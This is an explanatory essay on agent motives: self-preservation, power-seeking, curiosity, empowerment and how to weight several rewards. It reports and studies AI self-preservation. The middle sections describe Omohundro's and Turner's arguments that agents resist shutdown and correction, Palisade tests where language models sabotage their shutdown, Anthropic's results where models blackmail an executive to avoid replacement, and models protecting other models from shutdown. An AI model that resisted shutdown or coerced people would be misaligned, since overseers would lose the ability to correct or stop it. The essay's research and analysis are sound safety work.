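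Homeostatic rewards have the same problem. A robot with a full battery has a drive of zero, so by the formula above its future return can't be positive. If it drains to 90 and recharges a step later, it loses 100 and then gains 100, discounted to 90. If being off counts as 0, the robot would do better to switch itself off while full. The designer could instead treat being off as an energy level of 0, which gives a drive of 10,000. That removes the incentive to switch off, but a fully charged robot then loses 10,000 when a person switches it off.

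### Why almost any goal might be enough

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that a machine doesn't need a reward for survival in order to protect itself. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls self-protection a "drive", by which he means a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. His example in Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot built only to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so it will try to stop them. With the unstated assumptions filled in, the argument is:

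1. A sufficiently capable AI system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goals.
2. It can predict what will happen if someone turns it off.
3. Its goals will go less well if it is off.
4. It can do something to prevent this, at a cost lower than the benefit.
5. Its goals don't include anything that outweighs the benefit, such as respect for the person's decision.
6. Therefore it will try to prevent anyone from turning it off.

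Omohundro supports the claim about goals with a theorem from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. To be sure of avoiding such losses, it has to act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. He thinks self-improving systems will find and remove such inconsistencies. However, the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function contains. An agent can consistently prefer being off to anything else, or care only about its next move. A trained system may also be a collection of habits with no single goal.

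A system also has to represent its own shutdown before it can avoid it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) takes Omohundro to mean that we should be afraid even of simple chess algorithms. Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to an ordinary chess program, which searches only over moves on a board, none of which affects its power supply. His claim is about systems powerful enough to act in the world and change their own software.

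Being shut down doesn't always hinder an agent's goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goals, where the weaker one may do best to destroy itself and leave the work to the stronger. It also mentions a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A robot whose only task is to clear one table has no reason to keep running after it clears the last plate.

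The robot's choice also depends on how long resisting takes. If resisting takes it away from the table for a hundred steps, a heavily discounted reward won't make up for the delay. In the earlier charging example, the robot went to the dock first with γ = 0.99 but not with γ = 0.9.

The premise that designers can most directly change is that nothing in the system's goals outweighs staying on. Omohundro accepts that they can change it, which is why he wrote "unless explicitly counteracted", but he expects this to be difficult because he thinks a capable system will treat a barrier to something useful as another problem to solve. He also argues that systems will protect their goals. If a designer rewrote a robot that cares only about clear tables to care about the garden, it would do badly by its present standards, so the reasoning that leads it to resist the off switch also leads it to resist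 correction.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro claims that his argument holds for almost all goals but gives no way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supplied one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a robot is at a fork. On the left is a switch that turns it off permanently. On the right are three rooms, and it can stay in any of them indefinitely. If only its long-run average reward matters, its best policy is to go to whichever of these four end states has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among them. Being off has the highest reward in 6 and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of the distributions. With 999 rooms, it would be optimal in 999 out of every 1,000.

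Their theorems generalise this to all the versions of any reward function that can be made by swapping rewards between states. If one action leads to a larger set of possible end states than another, and that set contains a copy of the smaller one, the first action is best for at least as many of these versions as the second. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other end states open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any resemble the game's real score.

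Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best long-run reward averages 1/2 for a robot that is off, 2/3 for one that can choose between two rooms and 3/4 for one that can choose among three. They prefer this measure to empowerment, which depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. More power isn't always better for the agent's goal, though. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

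Designers don't pick rewards by shuffling them, which is the obvious weakness of the counting. A designer who wants the robot off at noon can give that outcome the highest reward, and then the other 18 distributions don't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it may be hard to find a reward that avoids the problem. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and the results about shutdown hold only for a discount factor close to 1.

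No real system satisfies these conditions, so it matters whether the conclusion carries over to trained policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two attempts to show that it does. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many kinds of decision-maker whose goals someone could change. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent which has learned one of the many goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner has since warned that trained policies don't generally optimise reward, so a theorem about the best policy for a reward may not describe the policy that training with that reward produces. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether today's most capable systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

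### Language models that face shutdown

A language model adds the third possibility, since its training text includes a great deal about people who don't want to die and fictional computers that won't let anyone unplug them. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, ran the best-known tests of how such models react to being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish described them in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model worked through simple maths problems on a virtual computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. The researchers recorded whether the model interfered with the shutdown.

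In Palisade's early results, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they didn't. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Models differed greatly, and some interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, the models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

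In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, might explain why models interfered with shutdown. They ran Palisade's test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning it wrote before acting. The model treated the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

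This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the behaviour in those three models. Unclear instructions can't explain every case, since Palisade found that some models interfered despite explicit instructions. The goal of finishing a task doesn't explain everything either. Palisade found that models were more likely to resist when the message added that they would never run again. Whether a model runs again doesn't affect whether the current problems get done, so this addition should have made no difference to a model whose only goal was to finish them. A model that follows patterns in human text might well react to it, because it makes the shutdown sound like a death.

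Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested how 16 models responded to a threat of replacement. Each model handled email for a fictional company, and the messages revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In one comparison, instructions that ruled out this sort of behaviour reduced the rate from 96% to 37%. The blackmail disappeared in a control condition where nobody planned to replace the model and its assigned goal didn't conflict with the company's plans.

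Anthropic had already run a test similar to replacing the robot with an equally good one. According to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model still used blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. If it had wanted to survive only to achieve its goals, it should have accepted being replaced, like the weaker of the two systems in the LessWrong example. The result counts against a purely instrumental motive, unless the model didn't believe the emails. It fits a copied pattern better, because characters in thrillers usually resist being replaced, even when they learn that their replacement is excellent. It would also fit a learned desire to keep running.

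The result calls for caution because the scenario resembles a thriller. The researchers made blackmail almost the only way for the model to save itself, and any reader would have seen the affair as a clue. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. A model that was just playing along with a story should have been more willing to blackmail in a test. But a model may also behave well whenever it suspects it is being graded, and the researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached.

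In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language models in a simulated grid world where each agent had to gather energy to stay alive. All the agents told to fetch treasure did so when the route was safe, but as few as a third did when it crossed a deadly zone. Nobody had trained these models with a reward for energy in that world, so they must have brought the behaviour with them, either as a copied pattern or as a sensible inference that a dead agent can't deliver treasure.

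Experiments from 2026 found shutdown resistance in new settings but didn't establish its cause. Palisade put a language model in charge of a robot dog on patrol, and in three of ten physical trials the model acted to prevent a person from shutting it down. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models sometimes interfered with the shutdown of another AI model, though nobody had asked them to protect it. A reward for a model's own survival wouldn't produce this behavior, but imitation could, because loyalty between colleagues is common in human text.

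Anthropic came to favour the same kind of explanation for its own results, saying in 2026 that it believed the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. It also reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmailed anyone in this test, after training that included explanations of good behaviour and stories about AI systems behaving well. Removing the behaviour with different text would support the view that text produced it, but training can also suppress a behaviour that has another cause, and later models may recognise the published test.

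### Should a designer want this drive?

A robot that doesn't protect itself is expensive to own because it will drive off ledges, run its battery flat and burn out its motors on stuck drawers. Task rewards would eventually teach it to avoid these failures, but only after it had broken itself several times, whereas a homeostatic reward gives it a signal before the damage happens. Homeostatic rewards also stop encouraging the robot to collect energy once it reaches its target level, while a robot rewarded for every unit of energy will keep collecting. Fisher argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that self-preservation needn't endanger people if engineers design it properly.

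A designer can get most of these benefits without rewarding the robot for staying on. Penalties for collisions and low batteries protect it from accidents without giving it much reason to avoid being turned off. A reward for each step of operation does give it a reason, because the robot loses all future per-step rewards when someone turns it off. At γ = 0.99, even 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1, the same as the reward for a clear table.

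Even then, the robot still has an instrumental reason to resist shutdown. If it expects a return of 0.74 from clearing the table, it loses that return when it is shut down. The designer could make it indifferent by giving it a reward of exactly 0.74 whenever a person presses the shutdown button. But an indifferent robot has no reason to keep the button working, and wouldn't spend even one step repairing a loose wire. If the reward is even slightly too high, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off.

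*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) takes another approach, making the robot unsure what the person wants. Suppose the robot thinks that clearing the table now is equally likely to be worth +10 to her, because guests are coming, or −10, because she is in the middle of a jigsaw puzzle. If it goes ahead, its expected value is 0. If it waits and lets her switch it off when she objects, its expected value is 5, because it gets 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason weakens as the robot becomes surer of what she wants, or if it comes to think she often presses the switch by mistake.

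## Can compression progress explain the other motives?

A robot rewarded only for compression progress might still explore, copy its owner and keep its battery charged. Someone who claims that compression progress underlies these other motives could mean any of three things:

- **Same quantity:** the other motive is compression progress under another name, so both rewards rank the agent's options alike.
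- **Instrumental motive:** an agent rewarded only for compression progress would pursue the other thing as a means to it.
- **Shared origin:** natural selection produced both motives because both helped animals survive and breed.

Another motive could be identical to compression progress, a means to it, or a product of the same origin. Removing the compression reward and continuing to train the agent would distinguish these cases. A motive identical to compression progress would lose its reward immediately. A motive that is a means to it would fade as the agent learned that it no longer led to reward, and one that only shares an origin would persist. A shared origin would not make compression progress more fundamental, since one could equally say that self-preservation underlies curiosity.

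### Curiosity

Learning progress is the same as compression progress if the designer measures errors in bits, scores the old and new world models on the agent's whole history, and counts the bits needed to describe each model. Few systems do all of this. MAGELLAN, for example, tracks success rates, which can rise even when the agent has learned nothing. An agent would succeed more often at opening drawers if somebody oiled them.

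A robot's lifetime totals of surprise and compression progress nearly agree only if its world has no randomness and the robot eventually masters it, because its final compressed record is then short. A television showing random noise adds to total surprise but not to compression progress.

Information gain is closer to compression progress. For a coin of unknown bias, both average about 0.72/N bits on the Nth flip, once N is large. A novelty bonus of 1/N shrinks at the same rate, so if every room held one such coin, a robot that counted visits would behave much like one that sought information. The two robots would behave differently if some rooms contained much more to learn than others, because the novelty bonus is the same for a library and an empty cupboard after the same number of visits.

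A progress-seeker can still pursue novelty as a means to progress, like the agent that learned to open unopened red boxes. The people who kept returning to 50 random pictures don't fit this well, since they could learn little more from them. A shared origin explains their behavior more easily, since animals that wandered into new places sometimes found food, whether or not they learned anything general.

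### Imitation

Behavioural cloning shortens the code for a demonstrator's actions, but an imitation reward depends on how short the code is, while compression progress is the rate at which it gets shorter. In the earlier example of four turns, compression progress is the saving of 0.8 bits, which the robot makes only once. A robot with an imitation reward can receive as much on the thousandth evening as on the tenth, whereas a robot rewarded for compression progress stops getting reward from watching its owner once it has learned her habits.

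Predicting what someone will do is also different from doing it. The robot's world model can correctly predict that she will turn left while the robot turns right or stands still.

Compression progress could give a robot some reason to imitate its owner, because the history that Schmidhuber's agent compresses includes its own actions. A robot that behaved like its owner could use one model for both of them, which would make the compressed history shorter. But spinning in circles would make it even shorter, and in both cases the reward would stop once the compressor had learned the pattern.

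Imitation makes more sense as an instrumental motive. If an agent seeking compression progress had watched a person cross the pit that stopped the curious Mario agent, it would have had a reason to copy the key presses. But it would copy selectively. It might try a needless tap on a puzzle box once or twice to learn what it did, then stop. Children who keep making such taps, especially for the adult who showed them, seem to have another motive.

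Natural selection could have favoured both copying and compression because both help a child acquire knowledge with little effort. This is plausible but hard to test. If Cecilia Heyes is right that babies learn how to imitate from the adults around them, there may also be no inborn imitation motive to explain.

### What survival is worth to a progress-seeker

Self-preservation and compression progress are different rewards. A robot that has learned everything about its flat makes no compression progress by charging its battery, but it still receives a homeostatic reward for doing so.

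Schmidhuber does connect compression with self-awareness. An efficient compressor creates short internal codes for things that recur, and it would create one for the agent itself, since the agent is the one thing involved in all of its actions and observations. He thinks an agent is self-aware when it uses this code. The code could help the robot predict its own shutdown, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to avoid being shut down.

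The reason would have to come from lost progress. A robot that is off saves no more bits, so staying on is worth the discounted progress it still expects. Suppose it expects to save r bits today and 10% less each day after that, as the flat runs out of things to learn. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day,

value of staying on = r + (0.99 × 0.9)r + (0.99 × 0.9)²r + … = r/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2r

If it starts at 10 bits a day, the value falls as follows:

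| Day | Progress that day (bits) | Value of staying on (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 92 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

If resisting shutdown reduced the robot's reward by the equivalent of one bit, the robot would resist through day 42 but not after. Once it had nothing left to learn, its future would be worth zero bits and it would be indifferent to shutdown. A robot with a failing memory that expected to lose one bit a day would value its future at −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100 bits, and would prefer to be shut down.

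The value stays high if the agent has an endless source of progress. A robot with Yudkowsky's encryption device could expect about a million bits of progress every round, so it would have a strong reason to protect itself and the device.

This is a poor explanation of self-preservation in people. Bored people still eat and jump out of the way of cars. Compression progress would also reward some injuries, since a robot can learn about stoves by burning its gripper on one. Schmidhuber doesn't claim otherwise, since he treats bodily comfort as an external reward. He also acknowledges that his argument ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

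Schmidhuber's reason for building curiosity into an agent is that it helps the agent earn other rewards. An ideal learner with unlimited computing time would discover that curiosity helps it solve problems set from outside. A real agent doesn't have enough time to learn this from scratch, so Schmidhuber thinks designers should build curiosity in. Natural selection could have favoured inborn curiosity for a similar reason. That would give curiosity and self-preservation a shared origin, but the explanation would start from survival rather than compression progress.

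### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different single principle in 2005. As Aubret and colleagues describe it, they were looking for something an organism could increase from moment to moment that would help it survive, without its having to take death itself into account. Their answer was control over the future, or empowerment:

empowerment of state s = max I(A; S′ | s)

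A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent observes after the last one. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the observation. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions and is used only to score the state. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that an empowerment-driven agent doesn't have to choose its actions in the way that achieves the maximum. A simple agent of this kind scores each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest score.

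*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. If the robot can reach eight positions from the hall, it has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a closed door limits it to two positions, it has 1 bit. With a flat battery it has 0 bits, because every sequence of actions leaves it where it is. A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore keep its battery charged even after it had nothing left to learn.

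Randomness increases surprise but not empowerment. A button that picks one of 16 television channels at random gives a robot about 0.83 bits of empowerment over one step, because the robot can choose whether to press it but not which channel appears. Sixteen numbered buttons would give 4 bits, but a robot seeking surprise would prefer the random button.

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment for an agent that chooses all its actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead measures a person's empowerment when each action can depend on what has happened so far, which is more realistic for someone who can observe her surroundings as she acts.

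Supporters of empowerment apply it to much more than survival. Aubret and colleagues list the wish for money, strength and social status, which increase what a person can do, and the fear of injury, which limits it. But people also enjoy things they can't influence, such as the stars.

Control can also be trivial. Suppose the robot has a blank disk and two possible actions, writing 0 and writing 1. Every sequence of n actions leaves a different pattern, so the robot's empowerment is n bits. This is the most that two actions can give, so nothing else in the flat could provide more. A designer can avoid this by choosing which parts of the world count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects what an agent seeks to control. The sensor then determines much of what the agent pursues, just as Looks's weights would for compression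 progress.

### Csaky's programme

An agent can predict something without controlling it, as a sailor does with the tides, or control something without learning from it, as anyone does with a light switch. But prediction and control often help each other, because control lets an agent run experiments and experiments improve its control. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft from February, makes this a hypothesis within a larger research programme. The paper takes compression progress as the single core objective of people and machines.

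Csaky's reward differs slightly from Schmidhuber's. After the agent updates its world model, it waits for a fixed number of new observations. The reward is the number of bits the update saves in predicting them. The agent therefore gets no reward for memorising past observations, but its reward is delayed until the new ones have arrived.

The full objective also subtracts separately weighted penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing memories, which changes the value of survival. If the penalty for running the robot in the earlier example were half a bit a day, its daily progress would be less than the penalty from day 29 onward. If being off counted as zero, the robot would do best to switch itself off on that day.

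The first hypothesis is that changes which increase an agent's learning progress also tend to increase its useful control, and vice versa, over a substantial range of tasks. Csaky proposes to test this at a fixed budget, starting in simple grid worlds where experimenters can blur the agent's sensors or restrict its actions. Two results would count against it:

- The agent's predictions improve but its control doesn't, on tasks that matter.
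- The agent gains control by exploiting some trick that makes its predictions worse.

The draft reports no experimental results. It also doesn't say how large a "substantial" range is, and it doesn't separate results that would refute a hypothesis from cases that only mark its limits. A defender could dismiss almost any failure as outside the range. Csaky expects prediction, empowerment and task reward to diverge often, so even if the hypothesis is true, compression progress and control won't be the same quantity.

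Another hypothesis is that the need to keep interacting with an environment could explain why agents compress, rather than the other way round. Suppose an agent has poor sensors, can't stop interacting, and uses up resources with every action, memory and change of policy. Csaky predicts that it will learn to predict better because this saves resources, even if nobody rewards it for compression progress. The prediction would fail if tighter constraints only made the agent's behaviour collapse. Even if it holds, it couldn't show that compression explains the need to keep interacting, because the hypothesis assumes that need.

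### Expected free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston also starts from survival. Living things have to stay within a narrow range of conditions, so a healthy fish rarely observes dry land. In Friston's theory, called active inference, an animal acts to make its observations probable for the kind of creature it is. When it plans, it chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, G. In bits,

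G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of log₂ p̃(o))

The information gain is about the hidden state of the world, such as what is behind a door. The term p̃(o) is the probability the agent assigns to observation o, based on its built-in or learned expectations. It acts as a preference, so a robot built to expect a charged battery will try to keep its battery charged.

Critics objected that an animal that avoids surprise should stay in a dark room forever. Friston and his colleagues replied that a dark room is surprising to a creature that expects light and food. Suppose the robot gives darkness a probability p̃ of 1/64 and a lit kitchen 1/4. The dark room has 6 bits of surprise and teaches the robot nothing, so its G is 6. The kitchen has 2 bits of surprise, so if it offers 1 bit of information, its G is 1 and the robot goes there. If p̃ for darkness were 1/2, G would be 1 in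 both places and the robot would be indifferent. If it were higher, the robot would stay in the dark.

This answer works, but it depends heavily on the preferences, p̃. Information gain gets the robot out of the dark room only while it has something to learn elsewhere, and after that whether it stays out depends on p̃. Self-preservation and imitation can both be included in p̃, if the agent expects to be well fed or to behave like those around it. Nearly any other motive can be included too, because a designer can turn any ordinary reward into preferred observations by assigning higher probability to the rewarding ones.

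For this reason some critics call the theory unfalsifiable. Supporters can reply that it is a framework for describing agents, and that reinforcement learning is unfalsifiable in the same sense. If so, expected free energy expresses curiosity and bodily needs in the same units, but a designer still has to list the needs.

### LeCun's hard-wired costs

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, proposed writing such a list into the agent. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a design in which an agent uses a world model to find the actions that should cause it least discomfort. Part of the discomfort is an intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of separate drives:

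IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

LeCun suggests giving a robot costs for excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy. Other terms could make the robot feel "good" when it stands up, has an observable effect on the world, spends time with people or sees that they are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for violating hard-coded limits on behaviour. Training can't change these drives, and LeCun thinks this is necessary to stop the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. A separate module, the critic, learns to predict future costs.

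LeCun includes curiosity on his list because it gives the world model more varied situations to learn from. He leaves out imitation, which he treats as a way of training the agent, either by reproducing an expert's actions or by inferring what the expert is trying to achieve and turning that into a learned cost.

These drives are easier to name than to build. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could lead to kind and controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem about the intrinsic cost. The module that computes this cost can't learn, but its input comes from a perception system that does. A drive to see people happy, for example, would need a fixed detector that kept recognising happiness while the system's internal representation of people changed.

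### How short can the list be?

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, debated which drives a capable agent needs. Byrnes's shortest list was curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people, including their speech. Cannell thought curiosity and empowerment were enough to make an agent capable. He added altruism to explain human behavior and because he thought a powerful agent without it would be dangerous.

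Byrnes wanted the attention drive because a curious agent could otherwise spend its time on pebbles or a cellular automaton. He left out empowerment because an agent that wants to learn can work out that control will help it learn. Cannell replied that better prediction is a weak signal for learning how to act, and that seeking influence over the world would keep an agent from becoming absorbed in patterns in its head. He also thought babies hear so much speech that any good learner would pick it up, and that an inborn speech detector would at most make this faster.

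Cannell preferred to measure influence over the state of the outside world, which includes disks but not the agent's own memory. Cannell's reply depends on this choice, because if memory counted, filling it with arbitrary patterns would give as much empowerment as the blank disk.

Byrnes's main objection was that an agent often can't tell what will empower it. Lock picks, for example, may be useful in a city but useless on a mountain. Newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is useless to both at that age. Byrnes concluded that animals have inborn drives to practise particular movements. Cannell answered that empowerment always depends on what the agent currently knows, and that bats flap because their arms are built for it.

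They also disagreed about play-fighting. Cannell described a cat that had learned to avoid being pinned down by a dog, because being pinned left it with few options. This explains what the cat does during a fight but not, as Byrnes pointed out, why two relaxed animals start one. He seems right, though his bat example is less secure because he hadn't checked whether bats raised alone also flap.

Their dispute about status is harder to settle. Cannell thought that a child who has learned how other people think will try to influence them, and that status is a measure of that influence. Byrnes thought people have an inborn desire for status, which makes them want power. He pointed to status hierarchies in other animals, such as a bird called the Arabian babbler, and to evidence that genes affect how much people care about status. Cannell replied that genes could have this effect by changing how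 strongly a person seeks empowerment relative to knowledge, so heritability doesn't decide the matter.

A better test would be whether people seek status that gives them no influence. Someone who wants to be famous after death can't use that fame to control anything she will observe. Her desire counts against a pure empowerment motive, but she could have learned to want admiration while it was useful and kept wanting it afterwards. To rule that out, researchers would need to find a desire for admiration in children too young to have learned what it can get them.

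## Combining and weighting several motives

An agent with several drives has to trade them off somehow. LeCun's design attaches a weight to each one, and most curious machines do the same in a simpler form:

r = r_ext + β r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β is a number the designer picks, unrelated to the β in the reference-model penalty. Suppose clearing the table now gives the robot a reward of 10. Route A leads to the table, and the robot learns 2 bits on the way. Route B leads to the spare room, where it learns 30 bits but clears nothing. The total reward is 10 + 2β for route A and 30β for route B, so they tie at β ≈ 0.36. The robot clears the table if β is smaller than this and explores if it is larger.

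### Why a fixed weight is unreliable

The tipping point depends on the units. If the designer measures information with natural logarithms instead of bits, every intrinsic reward shrinks to 69% of its size and the tipping point rises to about 0.52. A robot with β = 0.4 would switch from exploring to clearing tables from this change alone. Similarly, if the curiosity reward is the total squared error over all pixels, doubling the number of pixels in each direction makes the reward roughly four times as large.

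Curiosity also fades as the robot learns. Suppose each visit to the spare room teaches it 20% less than the last, while route A keeps its value. The robot explores twice before clearing the table if β = 0.5, and seven times if β = 2. If β = 0.3, it never looks into the spare room, so it would miss the dishwasher if it were there. If the 30 bits are surprise from a television that changes channel at random, they never fade, and any β above 0.36 keeps the robot there permanently.

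In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) gave agents a random network distillation (RND) bonus in 61 Atari games, using the single weight that worked best across games. These agents had a 49% chance of outscoring agents without a bonus, so curiosity helped in some games and hurt about as often in others. The researchers then tried several weights on a smaller set of games, and none was reliably better. Making the bonus about as large as the game's own rewards greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge.

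### Separate estimates for separate rewards

One way to combine rewards is to have the agent predict each kind separately and add the predictions. Burda and colleagues did this with random network distillation (RND), so they could stop the predicted game score at "game over" but let the predicted curiosity reward continue into the next game. If both had stopped there, the agent would have been cautious, because a failed jump could have ended all the curiosity reward it expected. Agents whose curiosity reward continued past "game over" explored more rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, though their average score was about the same.

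The two rewards can also have different discount factors. In the RND experiments, raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 helped for the game's score but hurt exploration for the curiosity reward. Estimating the two returns separately did not help by itself. When both returns ended with the game, a single combined estimate did slightly better.

Separate estimates matter more when an agent has to learn with many different weights. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Agent57*, using a room of 15 by 15 squares that was empty except for a coin. Reaching the coin earned the agent a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Without a curiosity reward, the best policy is to go straight to the coin, but with a strong one it is to avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room. When a single network had to learn both policies, increasing the curiosity weight meant the network had trouble learning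 even to fetch the coin, because the curiosity values were so much larger than the coin's. Giving each reward its own network made learning much more robust.

### Choosing the weight by the score

Agent57 itself, a DeepMind program for playing Atari games, learns 32 policies, each with its own β and discount factor. It chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, a method for picking between options whose payoffs are unknown, as a gambler does with slot machines:

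1. At the start of each game, the bandit picks one of the 32 policies.
2. The agent plays the whole game with that policy.
3. The bandit records the game's score and gives no credit for curiosity.
4. The next choice favours policies that have scored well in the last 160 games. During training, the bandit picks at random half the time, so it keeps checking the others.

Agent57 was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a widely used Atari benchmark. Its predecessor, Never Give Up, divided its playing time equally among its policies and beat the human score in 51. The best weight for curiosity differed between games and over time. In Hero, strong curiosity generally worked best throughout. In Gravitar, the agent began with strong curiosity and later moved to policies that gave more weight to the score.

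Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the Atari's normal speed, to pass the human score in the last game, Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a more efficient successor that keeps both the family of policies and the bandit. The bandit compares policies by their scores, so it has no basis for choosing among them if all 32 score zero.

### Curiosity under a constraint

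Chen and colleagues wanted the weight to adjust itself during training. They posed the problem as a constraint: collect as much total reward as possible, but only with policies that earn as much extrinsic reward as the best purely task-driven policy would. Nobody knows in advance how much that is, so their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it by training two policies side by side. One maximises extrinsic reward alone. The other maximises

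(1 + α) r_ext + r_int

where α is a number that the program adjusts. Whenever the mixed policy earns less extrinsic reward than the task-driven one, α rises. When the mixed policy earns more, α falls, which gives curiosity more influence.

In the two-route example, the robot starts with α = 0. Route B is worth 30 and route A 12, so the mixed policy explores, while the task-driven policy goes to the table and earns 10. The gap between the two policies raises α until it passes 1.8, where route A becomes the better one. This is the same threshold as before, since 1/(1 + 1.8) ≈ 0.36, but the program found it without the designer's help.

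On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring the agent without a bonus and a 59% chance of outscoring an agent whose curiosity bonus faded on a fixed schedule. The weight on the score usually rose during training. In Carnival it fell, and the agent's score jumped near the end as it explored more, which no schedule that always reduces curiosity could have reproduced.

The method still has its own settings, including the starting value of α and how fast it changes. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for every game, but the gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with the intrinsic curiosity module. The constraint also depends on how good the task-driven policy is, because that policy stands in for the best one. If it has never found the table, an agent can match it and still do badly at the task.

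### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Another approach is to choose a bonus that can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. Shaping can go wrong. If a robot earns a bonus for every step towards the table and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect bonuses forever by rolling in circles. Their solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent

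F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Suppose the spare room has a potential of 0.5, everywhere else has 0, and γ = 0.9. The robot earns 0.45 for entering the room, loses 0.05 for each step it stays and loses 0.5 for leaving. If it enters and leaves on the next step, its discounted total is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If it stays one step longer, the total is 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.405, which is also 0.

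The bonuses cancel in the same way on every route. Over an unlimited future, they add up to minus the potential of the starting state. The robot can't change that value, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing further about the environment, any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the original reward, may make a worse policy look best.

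An animal's homeostatic reward, the fall in drive D(before) − D(after), is close to a potential-based shaping bonus. If it were D(before) − γD(after), where γ is the discount factor, it would be a shaping bonus with potential −D. Its discounted total would then equal the starting drive whatever the animal did, so it would give the animal no lasting reason to eat. Because the actual reward lacks the γ, its total depends on the animal's behavior, and it can act as a motive in its own right.

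Curiosity can take the same form if "state" includes what the agent has learned. A designer could define the potential as how well the current world model compresses a fixed recording, and reward the robot for discounted increases in that potential. The robot would get an early reward for learning, but this reward wouldn't change its best policy. That suits a designer who wants curiosity only as a means to clear tables, but not one who wants the robot to value knowledge.

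Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping bonuses learns exactly as it would without them if each state's initial value estimate were raised by that state's potential. Experience gradually corrects those initial estimates, so the influence of the bonuses fades.

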